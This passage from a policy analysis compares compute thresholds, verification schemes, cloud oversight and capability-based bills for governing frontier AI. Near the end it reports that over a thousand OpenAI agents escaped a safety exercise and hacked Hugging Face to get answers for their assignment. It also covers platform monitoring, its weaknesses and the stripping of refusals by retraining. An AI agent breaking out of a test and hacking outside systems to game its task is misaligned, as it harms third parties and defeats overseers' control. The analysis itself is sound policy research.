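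This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and the drafters accept that governments could abuse it. They argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny because it could give a few people enormous power. That may be true, but only people who already expect superintelligence soon will find the argument reassuring.

### Limits that ban and limits that trigger duties

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to cap training. A developer that exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may still train and sell the model, but must evaluate its risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The 2023 US order, since revoked, required reports on very large clusters as well as on large runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining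 Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives the order's cluster threshold as a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s, compared with 16 in MIRI's proposal.

Other proposed treaties also differ from MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four specify a compute threshold, and the lowest threshold for a ban is a thousandth of the highest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a license for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more and ban those above 10^27.

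| Law or proposal | Training FLOP | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to evaluate and reduce risks |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | Ban |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | License |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports |
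| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Report to the government |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Ban |

Grok 4, which was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be illegal under two of these proposals and would need a license under the other two. A reader of MIRI's post warned that governments would resist a ban that starts so far below the level any regulator calls frontier AI. The reader also suggested that lawmakers had chosen their own thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and MIRI's team agreed with that.

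Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the governor's request, argues that thresholds spare most companies from burdensome rules and focus regulators on the few that need scrutiny. It accepts that thresholds are imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp line. A good threshold is a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

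That is a strong argument for the European rule. If a model above the threshold proves harmless, its developer has lost some time and money on evaluations. If a model below it proves dangerous, the European Commission can still designate it. Caputo thinks the threshold will matter more in practice than the law suggests, because a regulator with few staff needs some way to decide which models to look at. But a wrong classification is still fairly easy to correct.

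The argument that a compute threshold is a useful first filter doesn't justify a ban, because a filter has to be followed by a closer check. MIRI's draft provides one between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where inspectors examine training runs, but above 10^24 it offers only the chance of an exemption. The case for the ban therefore has to depend on the claim that evaluating a model after training is too late. Someone who thinks that evaluations during and after training would catch a dangerous model in time has good reason to prefer the European approach.

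### How quickly a fixed number ages

The main objection to any fixed threshold is that a given amount of computing power produces more capable AI every year. Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress have gone up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates, using models from 2023 to 2025, that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. The older estimate was threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and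 fiftyfold.

These differences matter a great deal to MIRI's draft. If the research ban failed completely and efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take a little over four years for a run of 10^22 FLOP to produce a model as good as one trained at signing with 10^24 FLOP, the ban's threshold. At tenfold it would take two years, and at sixtyfold less than 14 months. After that, anyone with 16 H100s could legally train such a model in about 18 days without telling anyone.

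None of these rates deserves much weight on its own. Epoch AI warns that they rest on few data points, and that developers can tune models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure capability. It also gives one reason why the rate may be higher under a cap than it was in the past, and one reason why it may be lower.

Some innovations help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from using such innovations in ever larger runs, capping the size of runs would also hold back some of the efficiency gains, and the threshold would become outdated more slowly.

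But Epoch AI thinks much of the progress came from better training data, including text written by other models. The draft lets large existing models keep running, so people could use their output to train small ones, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Ansari adds that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For DeepSeek-R1 that would be below 4 × 10^22 FLOP, well within what the draft would let inspectors approve.

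Training thresholds also miss improvements that don't come from training. A model can often do better if it has more time to work on an answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole.

The obvious remedy is to update the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without going back to the full Parliament. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated limit in place.

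Lowering the cap brings more harmless projects under the rule and requires inspectors to find smaller clusters. Barnett expects that if algorithms keep improving, limits on computing power will eventually become unworkable, for example when a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. A cap delays dangerous models, and the length of the delay depends mostly on the research ban.

### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

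A government could leave part of the oversight to the companies that run data centers, rather than station inspectors in every one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. They suggest that providers protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers claim about their work, and refuse service to those who break the rules.

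Providers already have much of the information, since they know whom they bill, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time, or 1,000 chips for a month, and costs around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate. No provider would overlook an order that size, although a customer might split it among several providers.

Refusing service is also much more precise than cutting off a building's electricity, because the provider can close one account and leave the others running.

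But an identity check only establishes who the customer is. A company that serves a popular chatbot may rent far more than 1,000 chips for permitted work, so the provider can't tell from the bill whether it also did some training. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably work out the type of workload from technical data they already collect. Providers could not tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

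The 2023 US order began this by telling the government to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers at the frontier, since an American company could just as well produce a dangerous model.

Customer checks work better for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, than for Google, which would be checking itself. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own chips. But a provider has little incentive to report its own AI lab, so an outside auditor would probably have to do the checks. Strict checks in one country might also send customers to another.

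Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include identity checks by providers. MIRI's draft isn't one of them, but the checks are less necessary there because inspectors would already be in the data centers. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers toward renting through the cloud instead. They would still get their computing power, and the chips would stay in a few large sites that are easy to track.

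### Checking declared and undeclared sites

Rival governments won't accept each other's word, or that of each other's cloud companies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that what a country declares about its large-scale computing is true, and they have to confirm that it isn't doing any more that it hasn't declared. For this they propose six layers of verification:

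- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies

Each of the six layers, once fully developed, is meant to detect violations by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three, which rely on people, are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff and threatens the rest.

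*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an important method for checking declared data centers. Each data center would keep a register of everything its chips do. To check that the register is accurate, inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. The owner would then show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to have carried out an illegal run.

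Rerunning work to check it is easier if the same calculation gives the same result each time, but AI chips often give different results. A paper in MIRI's summary found that most of this variation comes from differences in hardware and software setup. An inspector who knows the setup can reproduce a model's output exactly.

The bookkeeping has to be very accurate if the threshold is low. New Carlisle has about 6 billion H100-hours available in a year. If 1 percent of them were unexplained in the register, that would be enough to hide almost 90 runs of 10^24 FLOP, but not even one of 10^26. To enforce a ban at MIRI's level at a site that size, inspectors would need a way to detect training directly or to make it impossible, for example by restricting the connections between chips.

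Undeclared sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still detect most facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because satellites can see their cooling equipment. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If the owner is trying to hide the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice.

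At the speed used above, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, 1,000 in a month and 100 in under ten months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 of them more than nine months. Searching for buildings is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a ban on runs of 10^26 FLOP, but not a ban on runs of 10^24. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is much closer to 10^26 than to 10^24.

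Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for the buildings that house them. This works well for new chips, because so few factories make them, but less well for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use, but anyone enforcing an agreement that forbids undeclared clusters larger than 16 H100s can't assume that.

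That leaves informants and surprise inspections. MIRI's draft agreement would offer whistleblowers asylum and give a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. But the agreement's council must approve inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

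## The case for regulating models and uses instead

Inspectors, registers and informants would all track chips, which do no harm by themselves. Supporters of the third approach would rather regulate models with dangerous abilities and how people and AI systems use them.

In 2023, after an open letter had asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that data and computing power are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses. Uranium and centrifuges, by contrast, are hard to get and have few uses, so an inspector can learn a lot from finding them.

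Computing power isn't easy to get at the scale that matters here. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. But Brookings is right that computing power has legitimate uses, so an inspector who finds 100,000 H100s learns much less than one who finds centrifuges.

Rules about uses don't depend on the hardware. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who was defending a moratorium on new AI laws, told a House committee that existing law can deal with AI-related harms, citing civil rights law, bans on deceptive business practices, and the power to recall defective products. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether the decision came from a frontier model or a spreadsheet. The news site Forkast reports that in September 2026 all the G20 members endorsed principles that favor using existing rules for each sector and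 advise against creating new AI-specific regulators.

This works well for harms that a court can remedy afterward. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, and it is unclear whom to sue when a model does something that no user asked for. The better version of the argument therefore adds rules about capabilities. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems.

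### Capability that doesn't come from training

Limits on infrastructure also miss part of what makes AI capable. A developer can add *scaffolding* to a finished model, which is ordinary software that lets the model run programs, search files, keep notes and try again after a mistake. The same model can do much better on programming tests with one scaffold than with another. Written instructions for a particular job and programs that check the model's work also help. Satellites and customs checks can't catch these additions because they are just text and fairly short code.

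According to *Beyond Training*, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a model trained at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty could match one trained with a hundred times as much computing power.

Some of these gains still depend heavily on compute. Suppose a model solves a type of problem half the time, and a program can reliably check the answers. Two attempts raise the success rate to 75 percent and three raise it to 87.5 percent, but each attempt uses as much compute as the first. A shortage of chips would therefore limit this method directly.

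It would also limit how many *agents*, or models that work through a task on their own, can run at once. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses 10^12 FLOP per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second needs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 could run eight such agents. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep undeclared could run about 130, and New Carlisle over five million. (The real numbers would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when writing text than in training.)

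Improving the scaffolding takes far less compute than training the model. If each agent writes a million tokens per task, testing a new scaffold on 1,000 tasks takes 10^21 FLOP, or 1/60,000 of the model's training compute. Sixteen H100s could do that in about two days.

So a limit on compute restricts the number of agents much more than it restricts how good each one can become. That would still help if the danger is millions of agents replacing workers or attacking computer networks together, but it would help less if a handful of agents could do the damage. Nobody knows how far scaffolding can improve a fixed model, though. If methods such as large teams of agents only work well with better models, a cap on training would limit those methods too.

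Scaffolding is also a problem for regulating models. A regulator who finds a model harmless in March can't have tested it with a scaffold that someone writes in June.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a law that defines the AI systems it covers mainly by what they can do. It would permanently ban superintelligence, regardless of how much computing power went into it.

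The definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reported that the bill itself sets a higher bar and covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference is big because today's best models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks already. Even the higher bar depends a great deal on whether "human" means an average person or the best expert.

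A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion precisely describes what the sponsors fear, but nobody can directly test whether a system meets it.

The bill would also pause work on less capable systems, which it identifies by a compute threshold of 10^25 training operations, the same as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

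The most disputed part is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
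- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing models already have some of these traits. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. METR, a nonprofit evaluator cited by Reason, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research. A court would have to decide whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating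 research. A test based on the ability to deceive humans is even looser, because a model that can bluff at poker would meet it.

Because the ban covers possession, it could also apply to people who have only downloaded a model with one of the traits. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so people who didn't mean to break the law might still face them.

Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. He is right that the pause leaves smaller systems alone, but this doesn't answer the objection about precursors, because a system of any size can have one of those traits. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden ability.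 But that would also prevent legitimate uses of the ability, such as finding security holes to patch them.

Supporters may also think the bill should reach existing systems. Its backers include several employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Someone with that view would accept losing some of today's models to reduce that risk.

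Critics disagree about how much of the bill to keep. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). ITIF rejects the whole approach in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, that China wouldn't stop, and that safety testing should go on alongside development.

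In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, or AI that designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress. This would drop most of the list, but it would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement, which Reason notes the current bill lacks. If AI does 26 percent of a company's research today, lawmakers would have to decide what percentage is too much and how to measure it. Developers can at least calculate whether they have crossed a FLOP threshold, even though it is a poor proxy for danger.

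### What platforms can already see and refuse

Most people use frontier models through a company's servers, and the company can monitor or refuse each request. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways of doing this: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and seven for enforcement. Fifteen already have the necessary technology in commercial use. Some of the twenty are:

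| What the platform does | Ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies customers and traces their requests | Now | A customer can spread requests over many accounts |
| Records the region that handled a request | Now | The record doesn't show which chips did the work |
| Reports the results of capability tests | Now | The reports aren't independent |
| Shows the model's written reasoning | Now | The reasoning may not reflect what the model is really doing |
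| Filters or blocks outputs | Now | Further training can remove safeguards inside the model |
| Restricts an agent's tools and actions | Now | The operator has to cooperate |
| Proves which model ran, using secure hardware | In 2 to 3 years | The four providers don't offer it for model requests |
| Proves mathematically that a given model wrote an output | In 5 to 10 years | Key parts of the technology are missing |

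"Ready" means only that at least one major provider sells or runs something similar, which might not satisfy a regulator. The ratings rest on documents from four providers and mostly on one author's judgment. A second person checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five.

These controls can be even more selective than closing a cloud customer's account, because a provider can refuse a single request or suspend a single agent. Providers also keep useful records. OpenAI, for example, normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, though some customers can opt out.

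But platforms handle so many requests that even small error rates produce many mistakes. The billion-user service from the earlier example handles ten billion requests a day. Suppose one in a million is for help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly refuses 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day it would stop 9,500 dangerous requests, miss 500 and refuse about ten million harmless ones. Closer monitoring might reduce these errors, but *Beyond Training* points out that watching individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more than watching training runs does.

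The controls also depend on the cooperation of the company running the model. *Beyond Training* rates each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of skill with four roles, such as an ordinary user or the company that runs the model. It rates output filtering as adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. It rates no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

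Locally run models are a bigger gap. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable chips can run it without an account, a log or a rate limit. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Why compute advocates aren't persuaded

People who want to limit compute reply that capability tests come too late. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A rule that requires approval before public release can't prevent harm that happens during testing, as this did. A cap on training might have prevented it,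 if the cap had stopped OpenAI from building so capable a model.

Mistakes about published weights are also permanent. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but officials could destroy only the copies they found.

Finally, to enforce a rule about models against companies that ignore it, a regulator needs to know who is training large models and be able to stop a developer that hides a model or refuses to have it tested. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is mainly about testing. It would have the Department of Energy organize mock attacks on advanced systems and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. But it also calls for a plan that includes continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk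 Evaluation Act of 2025*. The research organization RAND also wants the US government to know more about the compute behind AI systems, according to a summary of its strategy in Clark (2026), *Import AI 473*.

This is a good argument for tracking large clusters and for being able to cut off a developer that breaks the rules. It doesn't show that governments should halt construction or ban every run above a certain size. Even *Beyond Training* accepts compute thresholds only as a first filter.

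Physical enforcement also does little about models that are already public and run on a few chips. The best chance to prevent harm from such models comes before the developer publishes the weights. A government can regulate that decision when the developer is within its jurisdiction. An American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, though chip restrictions may affect how capable a model it can train.

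## Who loses computing power when the total is capped

Opponents of the data center moratorium call it blunt but rarely say how blunt it would be. That depends on how much of the world's AI compute goes to work that someone considers dangerous, and on which users would lose their chips in a shortage. Researchers have rough estimates of that share, and a year of rising chip prices gives some evidence about which users would lose out.

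### Five developers and everyone else

OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used under half of that compute.

The world total is also uncertain, because a chip can take months to get from the factory into a working server. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only about 16 million were running if the delay averaged three months, and about 12 million if it averaged six.

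In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each developer, with a range that it thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
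| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its Memphis data centers |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million. That is 38 percent of 16 million but 51 percent of 12 million, so the share is probably under half.

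The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable because a separate calculation from the company's cloud spending gives almost the same answer. The Google and Meta figures are much weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs DeepMind's models for companies, so DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the remainder "vibe-sy".

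Nobody has a full breakdown of what the rest of the world's AI chips do. Epoch AI lists smaller language model companies, models that anyone can download, image and video generators, biology, robotics and recommendation systems like Meta's. Most people would call these uses harmless, or at least not dangerous in the way a frontier model is, but they might not miss all of them. A moratorium that made ads slightly less well targeted would be easier to defend than one that delayed drug research.

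These figures cover chips already running, but a construction halt would block future ones. The five developers had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates. If the world's operating stock tripled in 2025, as the stock of chips sold did, their share rose from 27 to 38 percent that year, and they took about 44 percent of the new capacity. Frontier developers would therefore bear somewhat more of the loss from a construction halt than their share of existing chips suggests.

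A cap on total computing power would be better aimed if the leading companies' share kept growing. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

### How much goes to training

Even a frontier developer uses most of its chips for work other than final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), which includes experiments as well as training, and about $2 billion on inference. Epoch AI took these totals, which include projections for the last months of the year, from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors.

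It then estimated what the final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of renting a chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour). The low ends of all three ranges give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, though all three errors are unlikely to go in the same direction. The central estimate for the final runs of GPT-4.5 and the year's other models was about $500 million in total, or 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending.

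OpenAI could have been unusual, so Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the FLOP involved, the efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them. Because chip efficiency and rental prices are uncertain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. In their central estimates, final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

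The estimates are very uncertain. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 24 percent. The basic finding that final runs are a minority of R&D spending still holds.

Denain and Wu warn that spending isn't the same as FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the operations than of the money. For a limit on capacity, though, spending is probably the better measure, because chips that one company has reserved are unavailable to others even when idle.

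### What a proportional cut would hit

Suppose the five developers hold 45 percent of the world's AI compute and all divide it as OpenAI did in 2024. Then the shares of the world total are:

- all R&D: 45 percent × 5/7 ≈ 32 percent
- final runs, as part of that: 45 percent × 0.5/7 ≈ 3 percent
- inference: 45 percent × 2/7 ≈ 13 percent

The remaining 55 percent belongs to everyone else. If a cap removed a tenth of the world's AI chips and cut every use by the same proportion, about 3 percent of the lost capacity would have been used for final training runs at the frontier, and 32 percent for frontier R&D of any kind.

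These numbers are only illustrative, since developers divide their compute differently. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D took 60 percent. OpenAI's R&D share was 71 percent in 2024, but its split was about even by 2025. With the newer 38 percent share and an even split, R&D falls to 19 percent of the world total and final runs to 2 percent. At the other extreme, final runs come to 8 percent if only 12 million chips are running and developers match OpenAI's 2024 split and MiniMax's ratio of final runs to R&D.

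If the target is final training runs, more than nine-tenths of a cut in total capacity falls on other uses. Including experiments in the target makes the share that falls on it about ten times as large on the 2024 figures, but most of the cut still affects other uses.

There are good reasons to count experiments toward the cap. Developers use them to learn how to build the next model, and what one company learns can spread to others, who then need fewer experiments of their own. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher. Someone who tracked only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

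But R&D also includes safety research, failed ideas and work on products that nobody considers dangerous. Even the final runs include some of these products, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora Turbo. Counting all R&D as dangerous therefore overstates how selective a capacity limit is, and counting only final runs understates it. MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban some research, falls between these two ways of counting.

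### The highest bidder

A cap would take more chips from some uses than from others. When demand grows and supply can't, the price of renting a chip rises until some users stop renting. The users who can pay the most keep their access, and how much they can pay has little to do with whether their work is safe.

The market has been moving this way without a cap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the mid-October 2026 price from a different index, based on actual transactions, as $2.74. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, and most market observers had expected the H100 to do the same, according to SemiAnalysis. But demand for AI agents and for image and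 video generation grew faster than supply, and more expensive memory chips made some operators delay new clusters.

A university group with a $100,000 grant could rent an H100 for about 59,000 hours at the first of these prices and 36,000 at the last. It lost almost 40 percent of its computing power in a year, though this figure is rough because the two indexes differ. A company whose revenue grows with its computing power can pass some of the price increase on to its customers, but the university group has to do less research.

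Small renters have trouble finding chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none left. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such deals, so it is well placed to know, but it also has an interest in a busy market. Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a large cloud provider, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three. A research group with two years of funding can't easily sign a three-year contract.

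Large AI developers avoid much of this by reserving computing power early. They dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, many for clusters of 50 megawatts or more, and they have been renewing their old H100 contracts instead of letting the chips return to the market. A cap would make those contracts more valuable and would do the most harm to people whose contracts are about to end or who never had one.

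Anthropic's accounts show how much a frontier developer will pay when it runs short of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5 billion, about half of its compute and infrastructure spending, on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It made an operating loss as a result. But it had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so it could keep outbidding a university for a very long time.

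The company also rents all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its rival SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX agreed to rent Google another 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. A halt to construction would not have prevented either deal. Both deals moved chips from one frontier developer to another that wanted them more, at a price no university or hospital could have matched.

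However, frontier developers don't get all the computing power they want either, and researchers inside them can lose out. OpenAI's finance chief said in the spring that the company was "making some very tough trades" for lack of compute, according to Tunguz. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google cut the computing power of a team under Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, and that he soon left for OpenAI.

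The calculation depends on what a developer would cut first, which is unclear. Because inference brings in money now and experiments pay off later, if at all, a company short of chips might protect its paying users and slow its research. That would make a cap more selective than a proportional cut. But a company that fears falling behind its rivals might protect its research instead and raise prices for users. OpenAI's shift toward inference between 2024 and 2025 fits the first possibility, but the company's total compute grew fourfold over that period, so the shift is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if growth stopped.

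Even the richest bidders could not expand forever under a cap. If the world's AI compute had been frozen at 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the five developers could have expanded their compute at most 2.6-fold, by taking every chip from everyone else. Their compute had grown more than fourfold in the previous year, so at that pace they would have reached the limit in about eight months. They would probably have had to stop sooner, because Google and Meta earn too much from advertising to give up all the chips that support it. A hard cap would therefore slow frontier AI, but much of the burden would fall on other users first.

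Capping the size of training runs would instead lower the price of computing power, because developers would need fewer chips for training and could rent out the rest or use them for inference. A cap that affected only final runs would free up about 3 percent of world capacity, too little to help scientists much, but one that also stopped most frontier R&D could free up ten times as much.

### Setting some aside for science

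Scientists already have only a small part of the world's AI compute. Private companies control 80 percent, according to an Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers summarized in Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, and not all of the rest is for research. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100. That is a lot for a university, but only about 0.03 percent of the world total.

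Governments have begun to share public computing power more widely. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. California's SB 53 provides for a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Both could serve as models for protecting science from a cap, though neither is meant for that purpose.

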